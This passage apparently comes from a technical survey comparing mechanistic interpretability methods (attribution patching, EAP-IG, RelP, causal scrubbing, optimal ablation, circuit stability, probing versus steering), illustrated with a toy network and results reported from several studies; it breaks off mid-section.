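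Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched site, not from curvature at the site itself. They found that the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. But another of their results suggests that the activation function matters a great deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches made just before the activation function and 4.3% for patches made just after it, with no other step in between.

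### Repairs

The table shows how far y falls in the toy network when a site's source value is 0, according to several methods. The values in the repair rows come from applying each paper's method to the toy formula, not from the papers' own results.

| Method | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged gradients, all values moving together (EAP-IG) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
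| Altered backward rules (RelP) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One second-order correction | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

**Averaging gradients.** Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of sites, by multiplying the change in what one component sends by the gradient at the component that receives it. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, a single gradient underestimates the effect wherever the measured output is locally flat, even if the connection is important. An extreme case arises when researchers measure how far the patched output has moved from the original. That distance is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient is zero everywhere and every connection gets a score of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts:

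score = (sender's source value − sender's base value) · (average gradient at the receiver)

This gives h3 the right score in the toy network but makes the scores for h1 and h2 wrong. As h1 falls to 0, h2 falls with it, so the average slope for h1 is 4 instead of 5. Zhang and Wang make the same point about real models. EAP-IG measures what a connection contributes while everything changes together, not the effect of changing it alone. Using more blends would make the average more precise but no closer to the effect of a patch.

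**Altering the backward rules.** RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method designed to conserve the total score as it passes back through the layers. RelP treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant and an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, its output divided by its input. Where two values multiply each other, as in the gates of some models, it gives each half the credit.

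In the toy network, min(h3, 1) turns 2 into 1, so RelP's coefficient is 0.5 and the score for h3 is correct. But this rule is exact only for patches to 0. Patching h3 from 2 to 1 doesn't change the output, yet the rule predicts a fall of 0.5. Splitting the credit for 2·h1·h2 also makes the scores for h1 and h2 too low.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person who receives something. They used eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For five of these models, the table gives the correlations of attribution patching and RelP, in that order, with the exact effects.

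| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. Its agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest of them. A method can also have a high correlation and still make serious errors. In the toy network, attribution patching and RelP both correlate at 0.98 with the exact effects, although attribution patching misses h3 completely and RelP underestimates h1 and h2.

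Zhang and Wang add back the second-order term, the one with H. They compute only the product of H and the change in the activation (a Hessian-vector product), not the full matrix, which takes one extra backward pass. Suppose the output is h², and a patch changes h from 3 to 1. The true change is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching gives 6·(−2) = −12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½·2·(−2)² = 4, and the corrected estimate is −8.

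The correction doesn't change the score for h3, because a flat line has no curvature. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into smaller steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. Five steps would give 0.8 for h3, close to the true effect of 1.

They tested this on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the error when integrated gradients is applied to one head at a time.

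| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

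The correction helped a lot on most IOI tests but very little on fact-recall tests. On Pythia-410M's IOI test, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Attribution patching was much more accurate across all heads, including the many with small effects. Its median error was 4–7% in four models, and a single correction reduced this to about 1% or less.

Those medians matter less to someone looking for a few important heads. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Researchers can use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components,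 and only about a third of those had errors that large.

More accurate scores for single components usually led to better circuits too. Zhang and Wang selected circuits for six model-task combinations from the *MIB* benchmark. On five of them, the circuits from their multi-step method recovered more of the model's performance and matched the full model more closely than those from EAP-IG. On the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG recovered more of the performance. Testing a circuit changes many connections at once, so exact effects for single connections don't guarantee the best circuit.

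*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) runs exact patches on a small sample of sites and uses the errors in their gradient estimates to correct the estimates for the other sites. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so the method shifts every untested estimate by the sample's median error. With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same amount of time for exact patches of the sites with the largest estimates.

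The sample has to be representative, since shifts based only on the sites with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Errors can also recur across prompts. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% for factual recall in two models, but increased it by 52% for IOI in one of them.

### Scores that change with the prompts

Even a perfect estimate describes only one pair of prompts, and researchers usually average over many. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated both exact effects and EAP scores for the connections in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score was often larger than that score's mean. EAP scores generally had smaller means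 and smaller standard deviations than exact effects, but the means were smaller by a larger factor, which makes it harder to tell an important connection from noise.

Méloux and colleagues examined the circuits that EAP-IG finds, but did not compare its individual scores with exact patches. Using three models and three tasks, they redrew the set of prompts 100 times and found a circuit for each new set. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either one. Part of this instability would remain with exact patching, because the true effects also vary.

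The choice of estimator also mattered. Seven versions of the procedure each found a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task about predicting later years. Six of these circuits disagreed with the full model's output in 19–20% of cases, but two of the six, both found with EAP-IG, overlapped by only 9%. One version summed each connection's scores and replaced activations with means, while the other took the median score and patched from a second prompt. The seven circuits had 10 to 33 connections, so a few borderline connections could change the overlap considerably. Even so, a researcher who ran only one version would have no sign that an about equally accurate circuit with mostly different connections existed.

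### An identity that looks like evidence

Integrated gradients can recover the effect of a patch exactly. The researcher moves one site from its base value to its source value, leaves everything else that feeds the later layers alone, and averages the gradient on the way:

(s − b) · (average gradient between b and s) = F(s) − F(b)

This is the completeness property with the site as the only input and the source value as the reference. For h3, it gives the correct fall of 1. If the site is a vector, the scores of its coordinates add up to the effect of patching the whole vector, but a single coordinate's score may differ from the effect of patching that coordinate alone. For example, treating h1 and h2 as one site gives them scores of 4 and 1, which add up to 5, the effect of patching both. Patching h1 alone has an effect of 5, and patching h2 alone has an effect of 2.

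The result is useful in theory but saves no computing time. An exact patch takes one forward pass, while integrated gradients with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate the same number. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang calculate that this would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 days on one GPU per task. Using a finite number of steps also introduces a slight error. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, derive a limit on this error that is proportional to the curvature along the path and inversely proportional to the number of steps.

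*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how this identity can be mistaken for evidence. McCann trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, then compared attribution patching's predictions with the measured effects of mean ablation. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three of the five were negative. McCann's explanation is that the gradient of a fully trained model's loss is small and mostly noise, which is an extreme version of the problem with h3. With integrated gradients, the correlation was above 0.9995 in every model.

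The prediction and the measurement are the same quantity by algebra, so their correlation tests only whether the code is right and the steps are small enough, not how the transformers track brackets. McCann calls this pass tautological. In Pythia-70m, the correlation rose from 0.05 with attribution patching to 0.98 with integrated gradients. The 0.98 likewise measures numerical accuracy, but the 0.05 is informative because the algebra didn't require attribution patching to fail.

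McCann also ran a test whose outcome was not guaranteed. After aligning the small transformers' weights, McCann used the effects calculated for one to predict those in the others. The correlations were 0.52–0.69, well below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. This shows that, even after alignment, the effects of one model's components are an unreliable guide to the effects of another's.

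In Zhang and Wang's experiments, integrated gradients on one head at a time should have matched the effects of the patches almost exactly, but the errors ranged from 3% to 64% across nine tests. Too few steps cannot be the main reason, because the error on Pythia-410M's IOI test was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The gradients and the "exact" patches may therefore not have described quite the same intervention. The multi-step correction approaches the same average slope as integrated gradients, which explains why the two have similar errors in the table. Until the mismatch between integrated gradients and the patches is explained, the table is better evidence of which correction works best than of how large attribution patching's errors are.

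### Three methods, one set of scores

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) provide a similar case with SAE features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They recorded feature strengths at layer 7 of GPT-2 small as it processed film reviews. From these strengths, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to predict whether a review was positive. They scored the features' contributions to each probe's output with integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP (software for computing Shapley values), using average feature strengths as the reference values.

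For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

score of a feature = probe's weight · (feature's strength − its average strength)

The rankings therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly treat as a check on their code. But the identity inflates one of their counts. They report that four of eight tests on the linear probe remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but three of those four are the same result under different names. Elsewhere in the paper, they count two of four.

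The formulas differ on the neural network, so the scores were no longer guaranteed to agree. The correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. Xie and Al-Moubayed then steered each of 116 features and measured the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The sizes of the attribution scores correlated at only 0.20–0.28 with the sizes of these changes, and the signs of the scores didn't predict the signs of the changes.

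Ablation gave similar results. A test on 20 randomly chosen features found no significant correlation for any of the three methods, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one. A larger test ablated features in 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the size of the SHAP score and the size of the ablation effect had an average correlation of 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural network. Adding a short clause with a positive or negative word to a neutral sentence gave better agreement, with a correlation of 0.54 between SHAP scores and the share of the change that each feature supplied. Deleting a sentence's only sentiment word gave a correlation of 0.25.

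Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods have found the features with causal effects. Their results support this but don't show that the scores were wrong about the probes, because the attribution methods explained a probe's prediction while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores, as a probe on the toy network can rely on h4. Every attribution method could then correctly identify the feature as important to the probe.

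## Do causal tests written in the same language accept the same explanations?

Xie and Al-Moubayed made the common assumption that interventions are more reliable than attribution scores, so they checked the scores against steering and ablation. Interventions can also disagree with each other. Several groups have designed tests that express an explanation as a small computation graph, match it to the network's graph, and compare the two under interventions. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three of these tests in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects.

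### Causal scrubbing

The interchange interventions of the earlier sections patch both a network and an algorithm and compare their outputs. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, patches only the network. It treats an explanation as a list of which activations are interchangeable. If a site records only whether a number is above 3, its activation on the input 5 should work as well as its activation on the input 8.

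Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The explanation is that site A checks the first number, site B checks the second, site D combines the two checks, and site C is irrelevant. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each activation that feeds the current node and has a role in the explanation, draw a random input on which that role has the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) qualifies because 8 is also above 3.
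3. For activations with no role, such as C, use any random input. All such activations feeding the same node share one random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at each activation that has a role, with its newly drawn input as the reference, until the process reaches the network's inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of inputs, and average the result over many reference inputs.

If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Redwood Research reports performance as

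loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

where the shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's answers with the wrong labels at random. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, three versions of an explanation recovered 88%, 84% and 72%. The most detailed version scored lowest, since it allowed the most replacements, with up to 51 inputs mixed in a single run. For a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along extra routes raised this to 86%.

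It is hard to know whether 86% is a good score. A few months later, one of the researchers commented under the post that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, said in the same discussion that the results had helped persuade the team to stop doing interpretability research. He suspects that one reason few others adopted the test is that it makes explanations look bad.

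### Three verdicts on the same explanation

Locally consistent abstractions, which Jenner had proposed separately, check one step of the computation at a time. For each variable in the explanation, the test requires

explanation's step(τ(parents)) = τ(network's step(parents))

where the parents are the values that feed the step and τ is the alignment map. Researchers can learn τ from data, except at the output, where it must leave the value unchanged. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing avoid learning τ, but they compare only final outputs.

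One of Jenner and colleagues' counterexamples is a network with two copies of the same mechanism. For example, suppose the input x is 2 or 6 with equal probability. Sites A and B both copy x, and the output is (A + B)/2. The explanation includes only A, and its output is A.

- **Interchange interventions** reject it. With x = 2 in the base run and x = 6 in the source run, patching A gives an output of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, but the explanation predicts 6.
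- **Causal scrubbing** rejects it if the measure is the squared difference between output and input. B has no role in the explanation, so its value comes from a random input. Half the time this shifts the output by 2, which raises the average loss from 0 to 2.
- **Locally consistent abstractions** accept it if A and B come from the same run. Both are then 2 or both are 6, so the network's last step and the explanation's last step always give the same answer.

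The tests disagree because two of them combine activations from different runs and the other doesn't. The local test would reject the explanation too if it drew A and B from separate runs, which Jenner and colleagues also allow. Causal scrubbing would accept the explanation if it tracked the output instead of the loss, because the average output is 4 both before and after scrubbing. It compares averages over the whole dataset, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

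Other explanations divide the tests differently:

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only one of two averaged copies | rejects, using loss | rejects | accept |
| Every variable just stores everything it receives | accepts | reject | reject |
| A site that is always 0 stores a copy of the input, which the output ignores | accepts | accept | reject |

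The explanation in the second row describes no computation. Causal scrubbing accepts it because two different inputs never agree on everything, so there is nothing to replace. The explanation in the last row describes a mechanism that does not exist. No patch can reveal this error in the output, but the local test can detect it because no map turns a constant 0 into a varying input.

The number of simultaneous patches also matters. Jenner and colleagues describe a network with five identical sites, each computing whether x is between 5 and 10, and an output that follows the majority. In a false explanation of this network, two sites check only "at least 5", two check only "at most 10", one checks both, and the output needs four yeses. The network and the explanation always agree if a researcher patches one site at a time, but patching two sites exposes the error. With x = 7 in the base run,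 replacing the values at both "at least 5" sites with those from a run with x = 1 leaves three yeses, which is enough for the network but not for the explanation. Early versions of the interchange test allowed only one patch at a time and would have accepted this explanation.

Causal scrubbing can also mix more inputs than ordinary patching, because it treats every route through the network separately. If A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output, there are three routes from A to the output. Ordinary patching can combine at most two inputs at the output, one through B and one through C. Causal scrubbing can use a different input for each route, but the number of routes may grow exponentially.

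Nitishinskaya, one of causal scrubbing's authors, replied that separating the routes makes explanations more expressive rather than the test stricter. For instance, a researcher can claim that one attention head matters only to one later head. She also said that using only replacements that preserve the explanation's values isn't fundamental to the method, and that researchers should feel free to redraw the network's graph, because heads may not be the right units. Jenner mostly agreed but doubted the last point, since a claim about a redrawn graph may no longer be a precise claim about the original computation. This is a serious difficulty for any shared language of graphs, since two researchers can use the same test on the same network and still disagree because they drew the network differently.

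Jenner and colleagues expect the three tests to agree often in practice, and they don't recommend always using the strictest one. For example, an explanation used to flag abnormal inputs needs to fail on those inputs.

### Which value should an ablation write?

A similar problem affects ablation, where the only difference between two experiments may be the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they write the constant that does the least harm:

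a* = the a that minimises the average of loss(output with the site set to a, original output)

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

In the toy network, suppose h3 is 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, so that min(h3, 1) is 0 or 1. Writing zero to h3 changes the output by 1 on half the inputs, for an average squared error of 0.5. Writing the mean, 2, also gives 0.5, because it makes the term 1 every time. A resampled value gives 0.5 too, because it is wrong half the time. The optimal value is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every input and gives an error of 0.25. Adding a little noise to h3 leaves much of the site's information in place, because a value near 4 stays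 above the ceiling of 1.

Li and Janson compared these choices on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also tried a counterfactual value, taken from the same prompt with different names.

| Value written | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
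| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the network any information about the input.

The choice of ablation can reverse how good a whole circuit looks. Under mean, resampled or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found IOI circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had identified by hand and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made one by only 29%. The hand-made circuit therefore looks poor under the first three ablations but much closer to the best possible under optimal ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an error in the other direction, where mean ablation inflated the IOI circuit's performance relative to the full model's.

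Noise also makes an effect harder to locate. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt and then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. When they removed the subject with optimal ablation, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered an average of 1.7%. When they used noise, the highest recovery was 20.2%, and the windows centred on layers 15–23 averaged 7.0%.

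Optimal ablation is suited to finding how well the network could do without a site, and resampling to testing whether the site's link to the current input matters. Because the optimal constant is fitted to a dataset, it can supply whatever all the prompts have in common. If every answer were "Paris", the constant could push the network towards "Paris", and the component that normally does so would look useless. Redwood Research prefers resampling because it keeps the usual spread of activations and breaks only their connection to the current input. Redwood objects that zero and mean ablation remove variation, which is true of any constant, including the optimal one.

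### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in either direction, putting corrupted activations into an intact run to see what breaks the behaviour, or intact activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, because the first tests whether a site is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

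In the toy network, suppose every value in the corrupted run is 0. Breaking h2 lowers y by 2, but restoring h2 alone doesn't change y, because h1 is still 0 and so is their product. Redundancy has the opposite effect. If the output were the larger of h1 and h4, which are both 1 in the clean run, breaking either one would change nothing, while restoring either one would bring the output back to 1. An experiment that only breaks one site at a time would therefore miss both h1 and h4.

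Language models have partial redundancy of this kind. When researchers ablate one of the heads that produce the recipient's name in the IOI task, backup heads partly compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation still detects the original head, but shows less than a third of its normal importance.

Restoring can also miss sites that produce a behaviour, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier steps, and restoring it can be enough to bring the behaviour back. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring a single neuron is enough to bring back the completion. Breaking also finds the attention head and the word embeddings that the neuron depends on.

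*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-2, where a path of three connections from input to output achieves 86.7% accuracy on IOI with every other connection set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Removing one connection already breaks the path, so redundancy along it can't be the whole explanation. And 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, so the zeros probably push the model towards the wrong name, which would be spoofing as well as deletion.

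### How stable are discovered circuits?

If a circuit's membership depends on these choices, two careful teams may publish different circuits for the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one by one and removes those with little effect. They kept the threshold fixed and varied only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer. When ACDC replaced the values carried by removed connections with values from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 connections. Of the 608 connections found in at least one circuit, 174 (29%) were in all of them. When it used zeros instead, the average rose to 2,195 connections, and the shared portion fell to 302 of 6,951 (4%). Average accuracy was similar, at 90.75% with values from another prompt and 87.5% with zeros.

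They then searched for different circuits by penalising overlap with those already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both solved IOI perfectly but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common.

These results are strong evidence against a unique circuit for choosing the right name, but choosing the right name is a lenient criterion. When Chen and colleagues used another algorithm and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits rose from 6.4% to 34%. They attribute the rise to connections that preserve the model's general output rather than its ability to do the task. The rise also means that the earlier circuits differed partly because they had to reproduce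 so little of the model's output.

Méloux and colleagues, whose resampling experiments appeared in the previous section, also changed only the replacement value, running the same procedure in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with means and with values from a second prompt. The two circuits shared 57% of their combined connections on the task about later years and 96% on subject–verb agreement. The sizes and overlaps imply that the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one on both tasks, so the replacement value changed where the procedure stopped rather than which connections it identified as most important. Using means specific to each token position made more difference. On the task about later years, the resulting circuit shared 30% of its combined connections with the one from ordinary means, and its error rate was 41% instead of 19%.

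Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers redraw their data at least 100 times, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80%. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because some of it may be noise that better methods could remove. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports that warning. It compares circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each, in four models, and its CEAP method gives more stable circuits than EAP-IG with comparable faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, so pooling the templates can cause instability.

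Circuits found from different examples can differ in their connections and still give similar steering vectors. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Across two random draws of examples, the two circuits for sycophancy shared 58% of their combined connections, and the two for a second behaviour shared 77%. The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90 respectively, where 1 means the same direction. Averaging over many features hides the differences between the circuits, which helps with steering but not with deciding which connections the model uses.

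### Disagreements that are visible in advance

*Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing, patching and circuit analysis in one language, which makes three settings explicit: which sites a test changes, where the new values come from, and which results it compares. For a network whose formula is known, these settings are enough to predict many of the cases where tests disagree. A test that compares only outputs can't reject a false claim about a site that doesn't affect the output. A test that breaks one site at a time will miss a backup that fully compensates for the broken site. If the output depends linearly on a site and the loss is squared error, the site's mean is the constant replacement with the lowest loss, and resampling gives exactly twice that loss.

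The same settings don't show how much the verdicts will differ in GPT-2 or Llama, because that depends on how much redundancy and interaction the network contains, which is usually what researchers run these tests to find out. Beforehand, they can choose a second test that misses different things, such as restoring each site as well as breaking it, or patching sites in pairs.

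## Do methods that read activations and methods that change them agree?

In the toy network, h4 always copies h1, so a probe can read h1's value from h4 without error, but changing h4 does not affect y. The extra value h5 is 0 in every normal run, so a probe can get no information from it, but steering h5 changes y because the network adds 10·h5 to the output.

The list of basic operations gives a reason to expect both gaps. A probe reads an activation, fits a predictor, and compares its predictions with labels, so its accuracy depends only on how the network computes the activation from the input. Replacing every layer after the site would not change that accuracy. Patching, ablation and steering write a value and compare outputs, so their effects depend on what the later layers do with it. The list doesn't show how often training produces values like h4 and h5, so researchers have to measure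 the gaps in real models.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same directions for both reading and changing activations. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the methods that needed labels had 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. The detection test included difficult cases, such as passages that use a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

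For steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
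|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to make the desired answers likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
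| SAE feature whose automatic description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting (no direction) | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in averages were equally good detectors, but the probe steered less than half as well. Using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Across the eight methods that produce a direction, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only about 0.29. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the probe's weak steering, because Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths separately for each method and concept. They also tested integrated gradients and gradient × input as detectors, and both did worse than guessing, scoring 0.426 and 0.246.

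Theory gave some reason to expect the probe's result. The inner product that Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 converts reading directions into steering directions, which would be unnecessary if the two were the same. A difference in averages is closer to a steering direction, since it estimates how the activation changes when the concept is present. But the theory didn't predict how much better the difference in averages would steer, or where SAEs would rank.

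### A defence of SAEs

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the *AxBench* results understate what SAEs can do. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by comparing when each feature was active with the tags users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept only common tags, filtered the features by a measure of their effect on the model's output, and selected the 50 best matches. They then tuned the steering strength for each feature and used the *AxBench* ratings.

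On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. In *AxBench*, LoRA had scored around 0.6 on this model and SAEs had scored 0.14–0.19. Prompting still worked better, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" holds only for some baselines.

The two studies also set different tasks. *AxBench* fixed the concepts and then tested each method on them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best-matching pairs of features and concepts. Their concepts were probably easier too, since prompting also scored higher on them. But they point out that the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. They also say *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. However, *AxBench* describes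 choosing a strength for each concept, so the studies probably differ little in this respect.

Dropping the filter for effects on the output made little difference. Features chosen only because they matched a label still steered well, which seems to contradict the *AxBench* finding that better detection didn't improve SAE steering. The two results could both hold if a feature that closely matches a concept helps with both detection and steering, but many concepts have no such feature. For those concepts, the best available detector may be a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the concept. The selected features also beat random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so Jørgensen and Hansen's selection also favoured features that are easier to steer with.

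### Different directions for the two jobs

The best direction for detecting a variable need not be the best direction for changing behaviour. Suppose a researcher treats h1 and h4 in the toy network as one site. When h1 goes from 0 to 1, the activation changes by (1, 1), but the gradient of y is (5, 0) because only h1 affects the output. If the recordings contained some independent noise, averaging the two copies would measure h1 more accurately than reading h1 alone. The gradient is better for changing y, because a step of length 1 along it raises y by 5, while an equally long step along (1, 1) raises y by only about 3.5.

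Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the same division in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks included gender, language, emotion and indirect object identification. Each example offered two possible continuations of the same text, such as "she" and "he". They built directions from three kinds of data:

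- the activations after the model reads each continuation;
- the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to activations;
- the gradients of that loss with respect to the model's weights.

For each kind, they either averaged the differences between the two continuations or trained a small encoder and decoder with a single number in between. Each method's detection score was its worst result across several criteria, so good results on some could not offset a bad result on another. The intervention score was the average change in the target's probability when they pushed the model towards it and away from it. They allowed only interventions that kept a measure of general language prediction within 1% of its original value.

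Averaged activation differences were the best detectors, and averaged weight gradients were the best at changing behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold also added averaged activation gradients to activations, like any steering vector, and these had about twice the effect of averaged activation differences, so the gradients' advantage did not come only from editing weights. But activation gradients were worse detectors than activation differences, and most of their advantage in changing behaviour disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of selecting one.

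The activation directions and the gradients came from different positions in the text. "She" and "he" produce different activations only after the model has read one of them, but an intervention has to act before the model chooses. Drechsel and Herbold therefore applied the activation directions at an earlier position than the one they came from, while the gradients came from the position that makes the prediction. When they selected SAE features from the earlier position instead, the SAEs' average intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. This suggests that position doesn't fully explain the gap, but the check covered only SAEs. The choice of layer may also have mattered, because for methods that didn't train an encoder, they chose the layer by its detection score and then intervened there too.

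Gradients had an advantage partly because a gradient estimates the effect of a small write, and the test measured the effect of a write on the same kind of prediction. Anyone who knew which operations each method used could have guessed this part of the ranking. It was harder to guess that gradient directions would still work for the larger changes needed to alter a model's behaviour, since a gradient estimates effects only close to the original activation.

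### Removing what a probe has found

Another way to measure the gap is to train a probe and then ablate the directions it relies on. Usama and Chang (2026) did this for correctness in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to language models from eight families. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then tested the probe on another model.

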